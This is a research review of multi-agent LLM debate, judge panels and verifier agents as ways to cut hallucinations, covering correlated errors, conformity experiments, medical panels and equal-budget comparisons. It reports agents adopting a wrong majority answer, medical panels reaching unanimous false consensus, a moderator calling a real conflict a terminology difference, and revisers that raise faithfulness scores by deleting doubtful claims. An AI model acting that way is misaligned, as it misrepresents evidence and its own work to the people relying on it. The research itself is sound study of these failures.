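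The biography score measures consistency with a list of facts about each person from Wikipedia, not the share of the biography's claims that are true. Du and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge whether the biography was consistent with each fact, and ignored the facts on which it was uncertain. They acknowledge that an invented prize does not lower the score if it contradicts no fact on the list. Leaving out a doubtful date could also raise the score, if ChatGPT's verdict then changes from "no" to "uncertain". The agents tended to drop facts they disagreed about, so part of the improvement may come from deletion.

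Two other observations from the study are similar to later findings. When every copy of the model gave the same initial answer, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. Some debates also ended with all the agents confidently affirming a wrong answer.

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) made the first broad comparison of competing debate protocols in *Should we be going MAD?*, running GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, three of them medical. Debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. In the Multi-Persona protocol, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones because a "devil" agent had instructions to disagree with an "angel" agent even when the angel was right.

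Smit and colleagues told the devil's advocate agent in the Multi-Persona debate protocol that "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varied the percentage. At 90%, Multi-Persona went from the worst protocol to the best on a medical exam. On arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, strong disagreement worked better. They conclude that debate is sensitive to its settings and may not be inherently worse than the alternatives. But they chose the 90% setting using a sample of the same kind of exam questions, and it did not transfer well to another model, Mixtral. A developer who cannot tell in advance whether the agents' first answers are mostly right has no obvious way to choose the agreement rate.

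*Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues that found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when both used the same method to combine answers. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems also use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions that the single agent had already answered correctly.

### Debate on logic puzzles

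Debate can help a lot when agents can test one another's arguments. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Each character makes a statement, such as "Violet and I have the same role", and the agents have to work out each character's role. They first solve the puzzle alone, then debate one character at a time, revising their answers as they go.

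| Characters in the puzzle | Solved by vote before debate | Solved after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

The starting point is already a majority vote, so voting alone can't explain these gains. Extra reasoning might explain some of them, since each agent went through the puzzle again character by character, and the study didn't include a condition where an agent did this alone.

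The strength of the models mattered most. A mixture of strong models did slightly better than copies of one strong model, but no arrangement made up for weak models. Showing agents each other's confidence, letting them choose the order of discussion and adding a second pass made little difference. Teams whose first answers had no clear majority tended to finish with higher accuracy.

Agents contributed most to accuracy when they overturned a wrong majority, which they rarely did. An agent that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one team.

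In a debate over a puzzle, a lone agent with a sound argument can at least show the others where they went wrong, because the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. But agents debating a factual question, such as when a bridge opened, can argue only from memory unless someone looks up the date.

### Independent and shared errors

The usual argument for a panel is statistical. Suppose three checkers each judge a claim wrongly with probability *p*, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

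$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If three checkers each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half the error rate of one checker. This is the sum of the probability that exactly two err (0.096) and the probability that all three do (0.008). If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third checkers add computation without improving accuracy.

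Real checkers probably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose every checker misjudges the same tenth of the claims, and each independently misjudges a ninth of the rest. Each checker is still wrong on 20% of the claims.

| Errors | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Half of each checker's errors shared | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Always shared | 20.0% | 20.0% |

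Adding checkers removes the independent errors and leaves the shared ones. In the middle row, no panel of any size can get below 10%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a real panel has. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to checking a claim against a source. If *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth

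$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same judges erred independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

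Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many items on which people were divided. The correlation could be lower on claims with a clear factual answer.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, took statements that Wikipedia supports, changed a number or a name in each, and asked three small models from different families to judge them from memory. All three accepted 15.9% of the claims with a false number, about three times the rate that independent errors would produce. For false names, the rate was 3.1%, about 18 times the rate that independent errors would produce. These figures exclude claims that GPT-4o also failed to recognise as false, so they do not come only from very obscure facts.

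When the same three models received a trusted reference with each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false one. This was a best case because each reference directly contradicted the altered claim. In a harder test on scientific claims, a simple search program supplied the references, and the models rechecked only the claims they had accepted from memory. False acceptances fell from 21.1% to 1.6%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%.

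To save money, a developer might check sources only when the judges disagree. In the test with false numbers, this policy let through 20.1% of the false claims because the judges unanimously accepted them. For panels with correlated errors, Zhou and Lin instead recommend checking the claims that the panel accepts.

### Teams of different models

The panels just described already combined models from different companies, which is the obvious way to make errors less alike, so this clearly isn't enough by itself. Debates between different models have also had mostly disappointing results.

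*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents, five from each of two models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than the better of the two single-model teams. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7% after debate, while Qwen agents alone scored 58.8%. The exception was a team of Llama and Ministral agents, which scored 62.0% on the same problems, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. Agents in mixed teams yielded to one another about as often as copies of a single model did.

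*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best single-model teams. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study that had reported gains from mixing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 70B. The mixture beat the average of the two models under every debate protocol, but did worse than GPT-4o mini alone under one of them. Comparing a mixed team with the average of its members makes mixing look better than it is, because a developer could use the stronger model instead.

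Voting without debate makes better use of the differences between models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) pooled votes from several small models, and the pooled answer often beat the best single model by ten points or more on knowledge questions. When the same models debated for three rounds, they did no better than a vote over an equal number of independent answers.

Agents can also differ in the evidence they see. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, one debater might use a web search and another a fixed collection of documents. Two copies of a model that has learned a false date can then disagree if one finds a page with the correct date. Giving agents different evidence addresses shared errors more directly than using different models does, unless both tools lead to the same mistaken page.

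### Yielding to a majority

Errors that start out independent can become shared during a debate. If one of three agents is right but adopts the others' answer, the final vote is unanimous and wrong. Psychologists call this conformity, and Solomon Asch demonstrated it in experiments where people agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ran a version of Asch's conformity experiment on four open-weight models. An agent first completed a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is ..." They kept only the cases it got right. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completed the statement again.

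| Model | Agents that adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% |

A single wrong peer changed only 0% to 10% of answers. Hiding the agent's own first answer had a much larger effect on at least one model. When the researchers replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)", Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. A debate system that summarises or trims earlier rounds might have the same effect by accident.

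The researchers also examined the models' internal activations. To name the capital, a model has to work out that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain, though the word "Spain" never appears in the conversation. In three of the four models, the activations of agents that had switched to the wrong capital still carried the original country. The fourth, Llama, showed almost no trace of it until the researchers hid its first answer. Ni and Zou conclude that agents in a debate can agree less than their stated consensus suggests. Recording each agent's answer before the debate keeps some of the information that conformity would otherwise erase.

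Labels on the other agents also affect how often a model adopts their answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions together with a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models abandoned their own answer for the peers' 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another group. Even arbitrary labels had an effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

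In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer made people far less likely to conform. For the models, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no difference, and conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority came from the model's own group and the correct ally from another. In a team of agents from several companies, a correct objection from an agent outside the majority's company could therefore strengthen the wrong consensus. Leaving model names out of the messages would be a simple precaution, although the study did not test it in a working debate.

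Reasoning before answering cut the basic rate of conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Rates varied widely between models in both studies, so it is risky to assume any particular rate for a new model.

### False consensus in medical panels

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for these problems in systems that imitate a meeting of medical specialists. They ran six such systems on questions about medical texts and images, 14,400 cases in all, and had a separate model check each step for ten kinds of failure. The systems' accuracy was uneven, and many scored below a single model when that model was already strong.

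| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent states an observation that the case material does not support | 16.6% |
| An agent repeats its first view without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent gives no specialist reasoning despite its specialist role | 42.7% |
| The conclusion follows an agent because of its role, without checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| The conclusion ignores incompatible reasoning behind the same answer | 5.5% |
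| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but described the specimen label as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the panel unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. In another case, one agent correctly saw that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but two saw them as normal, and the summary reported the majority view. A third panel agreed on an answer although its three specialists had used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The moderator described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

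Deference to an agent's role grew from 35.3% of summaries in the first round to 68.8% in the third. Longer discussion may not be the cause, because some of the systems never reach a third round and the cases that do are probably harder. The percentages are also approximate, because medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's decisions and rejected 48 of the 200 that reported a failure.

These failures make agreement among agents weaker evidence that an answer is correct. When three specialist agents agree because two of them repeated the first one's description of an image, their agreement rests on a single reading of that image. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous recommendation as a hypothesis, and to look at the vote, the dissenting arguments and the evidence behind them.

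### Setting a limit on the risk

Some systems measure confidence by how much the agents agree. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, warn that agents with the same biases can make the same error, and their agreement then looks like strong evidence. Their method lowers a claim's confidence score when the agents disagree about the facts. It then uses a statistical procedure, Learn-Then-Test, to set a score threshold for accepting claims that keeps the expected share of false claims among those accepted below a chosen limit.

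With risk limited to 2%, the method had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler scores. If recall means the share of true claims that pass, the system would accept 717 of every 1,000 true claims instead of 474.

The penalty for disagreement has no effect when all the agents accept the same false claim, so the calibration has to guard against that case. If unanimous claims are often false in the calibration data, the procedure must set a stricter threshold or accept nothing. Such a guarantee holds only while new claims resemble the ones used for calibration. Zhou and Lin show what can happen when they differ, using a simpler rule that has no guarantee. Their rule correctly classified a panel as low-risk on claims that contradicted themselves. When the false claims were changed to ones with altered numbers, the same panel accepted 42.9% of them.

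### VerifyAgent: an Advocate, a Skeptic and an Arbitrator

VerifyAgent, the system described in *Beyond Self-Critique*, tries to get real disagreement out of copies of one model by giving them opposed roles. It assesses research hypotheses against published papers:

1. A retrieval agent searches for papers relevant to the hypothesis.
2. Another agent turns their abstracts into a list of claims. Each claim has a status (supported, contested, refuted or unknown), and each supported claim must come with a 120-character excerpt from an abstract.
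3. The Advocate looks for evidence that would raise claims from unknown to supported. The Skeptic looks for flaws and contrary results that count against supported claims. Neither sees the other's output.
4. The Arbitrator weighs both sides and updates each claim's status.
5. The system asks the user about unresolved claims, revises the list and decides whether to run another round.

The software checks whether an Advocate and a Skeptic are making the same points. It converts each agent's claims into embeddings, averages them for each agent, and computes the cosine similarity between the two averages. If the similarity exceeds 0.85, both agents run again with an instruction to avoid the other's claims.

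The tests covered 40 hypotheses about language models and used DeepSeek-R1 32B in every role. The comparison systems were a single critic and a symmetric debate, in which the Advocate and Skeptic had the same prompt structure.

| | VerifyAgent | Symmetric debate | Single critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average role overlap | 0.852 | 0.918 | – |
| Contested claims | 22.0% | 15.4% | 20.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 21.7% | – | 25.9% |

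The opposed roles lowered the overlap, but the average was still just above the level that triggers a second attempt. The measure also favors agents that discuss different things. A Skeptic that attacks the exact claim the Advocate defends would have a high overlap, even though the system needs that kind of disagreement.

VerifyAgent marked more claims as contested than the symmetric debate did, but its rate was only 1.9 points higher than the single critic's. The 40 hypotheses have no answer key, so it is impossible to tell whether the additional contested labels were correct.

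The stopping rule measures how much the list of claims changed in a round. Let *m* be the number of claims whose status changed or whose confidence moved by more than 0.10, and let *n* be the length of the list before or after the round, whichever is longer. The system stops when

$$\Delta B = \frac{m}{n} < 0.10$$

With 20 claims, one change gives an *m* of 0.05 and ends the process, while three changes give an *m* of 0.15 and start another round. The software matches claims by their exact wording and doesn't count additions or deletions as changes. If an agent rewrites every claim during a round, *m* is zero and the system stops, however much the content has changed.

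The experiment hardly tested the stopping rule. In place of a user, a script answered every question with "I don't have additional context", so in 36 of 40 runs nothing changed and the system stopped after one round. The system averaged 8.3 model calls, compared with 8.0 for a version that always stopped after one round and 19.5 for a version that always ran three. More than 30% of the claims were still unresolved at the end of 77.5% of its runs. Always running three rounds did not help, since the same was true of 85.0% of those runs.

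The difference in hallucination rate between the two systems was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). The rate appears to be calculated from embeddings, with an excerpt counted as a failure if its similarity to the claim is below 0.50. That would test only whether the excerpt is on the right subject. A separate model estimated how likely each excerpt was to support its claim, and the average was 0.34 for both systems. Opposed roles therefore changed what the agents argued about but did not measurably improve how well the evidence supported the claims.

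## Measured effects on false claims in the final output

A critic or verifier is worth adding if the final output has a smaller share of false claims than a single model could achieve with the same resources. Few studies make this comparison directly, and their results conflict.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a critic or verifier scores each claim in the finished text. The share of errors a critic catches doesn't show what the reviser did about them, and a correct final answer can rest on false statements. The baseline should be a single model with the same instructions, sources and tools as the team. If a model does the scoring, people should label a sample of the same claims to see whether they agree with it. The test should also count the true claims the team drops, because a team can lower its hallucination rate by writing less.

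Equal computation is harder to arrange. In a debate, every agent reads the others' answers, so later calls use more tokens than the first. *PACE* gives the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds, and *r* the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds and an *r* of 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as nine independent answers. A fair baseline would let one model answer nine times and take the most common answer. Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended text, so *PACE* recommends a baseline in which one further call reads all the drafts and writes the final version.

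If a single model does as well as the team with the same amount of computation or less, the team's structure has added nothing. Testers can credit a gain to the structure only if the single model does worse with at least as much computation as the team.

In a debate study by Choi and colleagues, which *PACE* reanalyses, whether debate improved accuracy depended on the baseline. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a vote over the same five agents' first answers, given before any of them had read the others.

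### A clinical study that scored the reasoning

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, measured task performance and hallucination in the same outputs. They compared four systems:

- A single model answers alone.
- In the panel, a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a clinical fact-checker answer in parallel, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
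- In the debate, three agents exchange answers over two rounds and an aggregator decides.
- In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three more write improved answers after reading all the proposals, and an aggregator combines the results.

All agents in a system ran on the same model, either GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.2 3B, with reasoning modes switched off. Each system worked through 200 items on each of three tasks. MedExpQA has medical exam questions with human-written explanations of the right answers, and EHRNoteQA has questions about a patient's discharge notes. In MIMIC-DI, the system looks for unsupported statements in a discharge summary and gives a reason for each one.

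The hallucination scores apply to the reasoning given with each answer. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, split the reasoning into atomic claims. On the exam questions, it compared each claim with the case and the explanation, then searched 346,691 medical passages for evidence on any claim still unresolved. On the other two tasks, it compared the claims with the patient's documents and also looked for claims that contradicted each other.

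Two of the researchers labelled 250 claims and 100 pairs of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. However, the two researchers gave the same label to only 64% of the individual claims, so their labels are a rather noisy standard.

The teams did better than the single model on the task in 23 of 36 comparisons, but hallucination changed clearly in only 12, where the 95% interval excluded zero. It decreased in four, all with GPT-5.4 mini, and increased in eight, spread over the other three models. About two of the 36 intervals would exclude zero by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all the decreases were in one model and all the increases in the others.

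Jang and colleagues also enlarged the teams of the best and worst models from three agents to seven. The table gives the share of false or unsupported claims on the exam questions.

| System | GPT-5.4 mini, 3 agents | GPT-5.4 mini, 7 agents | Llama 3.2 3B, 3 agents | Llama 3.2 3B, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 13.1% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 14.8% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
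| Hierarchy | 13.6% | 15.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |

Working alone, GPT-5.4 mini had a rate of 15.3% and Llama had a rate of 29.7%. Adding the four extra agents raised the rate slightly in five of the six cases. On the patient notes, it lowered the rate slightly in four of six. Only one of these 12 changes was statistically significant.

The study did not equalise computation. The single model makes one call, a panel makes four, and a hierarchy makes seven. The eight increases are still informative, because those teams did worse despite using more computation. GPT-5.4 mini's four decreases are harder to interpret, because several independent attempts by one model might have achieved the same.

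### Changing the aggregator

Changing the model in the last role had a much larger effect than adding agents. Jang and colleagues saved the proposals and refinements from the hierarchy and had different models combine them. The table shows what share of claims on the exam questions contradicted a reference.

| Proposals from | GPT-5.4 mini combines | DeepSeek combines | Qwen combines | Llama combines |
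|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing Llama with GPT-5.4 mini as the aggregator cut the rate from 14.8% to 4.4%, but GPT-5.4 mini had a rate of 4.2% when it answered alone. The aggregator sees the original question as well as the proposals, so it may have mostly answered the question itself. A developer with access to GPT-5.4 mini could call it once and skip the six calls to Llama.

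Llama also did well as the aggregator when GPT-5.4 mini supplied the proposals, so a weak model can evidently pass on good text without making it worse. On MIMIC-DI, a capable aggregator gave less protection against errors in weak proposals. When DeepSeek combined Llama's proposals, 23.1% of the claims contradicted the source, compared with 11.2% when it combined GPT-5.4 mini's.

### Showing models their own errors

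In all three team designs, at least one agent rewrites or merges text from copies of its own model. Jang and colleagues therefore tested how well each model uses criticism. When the judge had flagged any claims in a single-model answer, they had the same model answer again with those claims listed in the prompt. If a flagged claim was a contradiction on an exam question, the list included the passage that refuted it.

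| Model | Exam claims a reference refutes | Exam claims no reference settles | Claims that contradict the patient's documents | Average effect of a team, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | −53% | −33% | −22% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −31% | −16% | −27% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −19% | 0% | −4% | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −10% | +8% | +6% | +1.7 |

The first three columns show the relative change after the model saw its errors, and the last shows how much the teams changed the model's hallucination rate. None of Llama's changes was statistically significant. When Llama rewrote answers because of other errors, it introduced new self-contradictions at about twice the rate of the other models.

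The models that made best use of the list also gained most from working in a team. With only four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. Some of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, because only answers with flagged errors went back for a second attempt, which would remove some of those errors even without the list. This makes it more surprising that Llama did not improve. A control run with no list would separate the effect of the list from the effect of a second attempt.

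The panel's fact-checker was told to verify claims "against established medical knowledge", and an agent in the hierarchy was told to consult clinical guidelines, but neither could look anything up. These results therefore don't test a well-equipped verifier. The study covers four models, with one run for each combination. It counts unsupported statements but not omissions, so it can't show how many true points the panel's moderator discarded for having only one supporter.

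### Equal-budget comparisons

Most tests with equal budgets grade short answers, so they measure accuracy. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Each question, drawn from FRAMES or MuSiQue, requires several facts. The table gives average accuracy across the two question sets and four models.

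| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Planner and successive workers | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles, including a Skeptic | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate with mutual criticism | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

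The teams' lead at 100 tokens has little practical value because that budget leaves almost no room for reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the best teams nearly match the single agent, but the budget was a maximum, and the single agent used far less of it. On FRAMES with Qwen3-30B, the single agent averaged 1,307 thinking tokens and got 26.3% right, while the team with a Skeptic used 4,850 and got 27.1%. The budget also excludes prompts, so the messages agents read from one another didn't count toward it.

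Debate outscored the single agent in one setting, MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, by 47.0% to 41.9%. However, a single agent told to weigh several interpretations before answering scored 45.5%. Gemini's token limits are also only approximate, because Google's software does not strictly enforce them.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*. Then

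$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. The argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of what it has in view, and real models don't. When the researchers replaced 70% of a model's reasoning text with random tokens, the planner and its workers did better than the single agent.

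A second assumption, that the verifier's message derives only from *C*, matters more for fact-checking. If the verifier opens a document that the single agent never had, this assumption fails and the inequality doesn't apply. A fair baseline would then give the single agent the same search tool.

Teams can also find the right answer but fail to report it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent was right and the team of successive workers wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

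Other budget-matched results are mostly similar. *PACE* audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one quick answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Teams averaged 4.2 points lower than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

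*PACE* also tested debate on a task in which each agent held different evidence, so exchanging messages could in principle help. Debate beat a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but it did worse than a placebo debate with mismatched messages and worse than random guessing among the four options. Giving agents different evidence therefore doesn't necessarily lead them to use it.

Some equal-budget tests favour teams. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) used verifiers to check artificial websites on which other agents train. With a coordinated set of verifiers, 87.4% of tasks were feasible, compared with 70.4% for a single verifier using nearly the same number of tokens. After a repair, the coordinated verifiers check again for the kinds of defect it is most likely to have affected. This may be easier for websites than for the claims in a report, because a website's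 dependencies are explicit.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) reports a pilot on value-added tax in which a multi-agent design scored 83.0% and a single agent with a similar token budget scored 76.5%. The pilot had only 40 cases, too few to rule out the token budget as the explanation for the difference. The single agent used its extra tokens on a longer prompt, which barely improved its score. Using them for several attempts might have helped more.

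How researchers match budgets also affects the result. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier study that matched average reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per trial. The single agent in that study averaged 7.2 turns, and the centrally coordinated team averaged 27.7. Matching averages lets a team exceed the budget on hard tasks and stay under it on easy ones. The 2026 paper's protocol instead stops each system at a fixed limit on every task, counting all agents' hidden reasoning, tool calls and messages.

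### Summaries and research reports with a checker

In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested checking on summaries. In their full method, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first discuss which sentences the source doesn't support. Two copies of Claude then choose the best criticism of each flagged sentence, and two copies of GPT-4o choose the best revision. An automatic tool, MiniCheck, scored how well the source supported each sentence, and the researchers checked its scores against human judgements.

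| Version | Interviews | Meetings | Chat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o revises without criticism | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o detects, criticises and revises | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Full method with several agents | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Revision without criticism made two of the three sets less faithful. GPT-4o working alone through all three steps produced 60% to 85% of the full method's gain, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant on any set. On 100 long answers to questions, the score rose from 76.7 for the originals to 80.1 with GPT-4o alone and 82.0 with the full method.

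Here the division into steps seems to have mattered more than the number of agents. Two copies of the same model detected unsupported sentences no better than one, though a GPT-4o and Claude pair did slightly better. Detection was also the weak step. When people had already marked the unsupported sentences, GPT-4o's criticism identified the right error 95% of the time. The figure was 67% when the models had to find those sentences themselves, mostly because they judged unsupported sentences to be supported.

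As with FActScore, a reviser can raise a MiniCheck average by deleting doubtful sentences. Wan and colleagues focus on faithfulness and leave relevance and coherence to other work, so their scores don't show what the revised summaries left out.

The largest reported effect of a designated verifier comes from PTAH, a system that writes illustrated research reports, described in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The verifier had to approve the plan and each package of evidence before work continued. With the verifier, 87.5% of citations were accurate, compared with 30.3% without it.

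Several things besides the verifier's judgement contributed to that gap. The complete system made 12.8 searches per task, while the version without a verifier made 5.1, because the verifier sent researcher agents back for more evidence. Fixed rules also checked formats and tool use. Without the verifier, 32 of 100 tasks never produced a report, often because of parsing errors or wrong tool calls. That version did worse than ReAct, a simple single agent, which reached 37.3% with 4.2 searches. A more realistic baseline is WebThinker, a stronger single agent, which reached 60.7% with 5.9 searches.

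In clinical summarization, too, it is hard to tell how much the verifier helps. *AgenticSum*, by Piya and Beheshti (2026), uses separate agents to select relevant sentences from a patient's notes, draft a summary, flag weakly supported sentences and fix them. A supervisor agent decides when to stop. The flagging agent checks whether the notes support each sentence and measures how much attention the model paid to the notes while writing it. Piya and Beheshti report consistent improvements over a plain model, but the plain model also lacks the selection step, which could itself help or harm a summary. If the selector drops an important diagnosis, the flagging agent won't catch the omission, because it only checks sentences that are in the summary.

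*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports both hallucination and omission rates for stroke cases. The average hallucination rate was 20.6% for the multi-agent framework and 33.6% for a standalone model. Omissions also fell, from 38.5% to 24.5%, so the framework did not reduce hallucination merely by leaving things out. The result is more favourable than GPT-5.4 mini's small gains in the other clinical study. Because the comparison is with a standalone model, some of the improvement may come from extra computation or from breaking the decision into steps.

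### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A stricter check can reduce false claims partly by leaving more claims undecided. *FactReview* (2026), a system that reviews scientific papers, labels their claims according to the evidence. Removing its check on experimental design raised the rate of falsely supported claims from 6.8% to 12.7%, but it also raised coverage, the share of claims on which the system reached a decision.

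On 28 papers with code, removing the step that runs the code lowered coverage from 80.0% to 76.8% and raised false support from 6.5% to 8.0%. Running the code gives the verifier new evidence, so it can settle more claims and settle them more accurately. Only raising the standard of proof reduces false support at the expense of coverage.

### Costs in tokens, money and time

Much of the computation a critic adds comes from the work it causes other agents to do. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared adding critics with adding rounds of review on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its accuracy figures are for completed tasks.

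| Review | Accuracy | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Using four critics in one round and running four rounds of review each cost about $0.14 in critic calls. The four-round version cost more overall because the working agent resumed its task after every review, whereas it received the four critics' comments together and revised once. The single-revision version was almost as accurate and cost a fifth less.

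Running time depends on which calls can run in parallel. A panel of three specialists and a moderator makes four calls but takes two steps, because the specialists run at the same time, whereas four successive reviews take four steps. *PACE* therefore recommends that researchers state whether a reported time is the sum of all calls or the time taken by the longest chain of dependent calls.

Checking a long text claim by claim takes a lot of computation because the number of calls grows with the number of claims, and related claims trigger overlapping searches (*EAVer*, 2026). Ten claims about one bridge might lead a verifier to open the same encyclopedia entry ten times. EAVer instead trains one agent to organise the claims, searches and verdicts for the whole text. In MARCH, Li and colleagues do blind checking during training, which moves much of the computation to that earlier stage.

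A single agent that revises its own work may be cheaper even when a team is more accurate. In the study of reviewer precision described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that gpt-oss solved 56.8% of the mathematics problems in one attempt and an iterative single agent solved 78.8%, both fewer than either team. When they divided each system's cost by its accuracy, the single agent remained the cheapest unless one call to the outside evaluator cost as much as roughly 990,000 tokens. A human expert might cost that much, but another model reading a page would not.

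### Why the results diverge

The table lists the studies that measured support for claims, citations or reasoning. Their measures differ, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Design | Baseline | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Panel, debate or hierarchy without outside evidence | Same model alone | Hallucination: 4 clear decreases, 8 clear increases, 24 unclear | At least four calls instead of one |
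| Wan and colleagues | Detection, criticism and revision with the source | Original summary | Support score up 3.9 to 8.0 points | Discussions of up to ten rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Research team with a verifier | Same team without it | Citation accuracy from 30.3% to 87.5% | 2.5 times as many searches |
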